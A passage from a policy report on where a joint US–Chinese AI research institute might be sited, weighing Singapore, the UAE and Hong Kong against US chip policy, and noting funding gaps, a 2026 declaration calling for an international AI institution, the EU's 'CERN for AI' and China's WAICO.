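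American chip policy could weaken Singapore's claim to be a neutral host. On 1 December 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under-secretary of state, said that Washington wanted Singapore to set the standard for trusted AI data centres and needed to know who used their chips from abroad. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said his government can help the United States check companies there, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. This help may preserve Singapore's access to the chips, but a Chinese developer would want to know whether American officials could inspect the centre testing its model.

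The UAE could pay for any of the three designs, including the shared laboratory, but its recent alignment with Washington makes it a poor judge of disputes between the US and China. Hong Kong is too closely tied to Beijing to judge them well, and would do best with an institute that uses only published models.

### Money and sites

No government is known to have committed money or a site to an institute with both Chinese and American members. The closest official step is the declaration on frontier AI that Singapore joined on 21 September 2026; neither the United States nor China took part. The participants asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI systems cross certain levels of ability, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

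The European Commission has announced money for large AI data centres and compared the effort to CERN. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, a Commission spokeswoman said the initiative was normally for EU countries, so in 2025 even Switzerland could not be sure of a place. There were no concrete discussions then about Switzerland hosting it. The Chinese-led WAICO is based in Shanghai, and the United States has not joined it.
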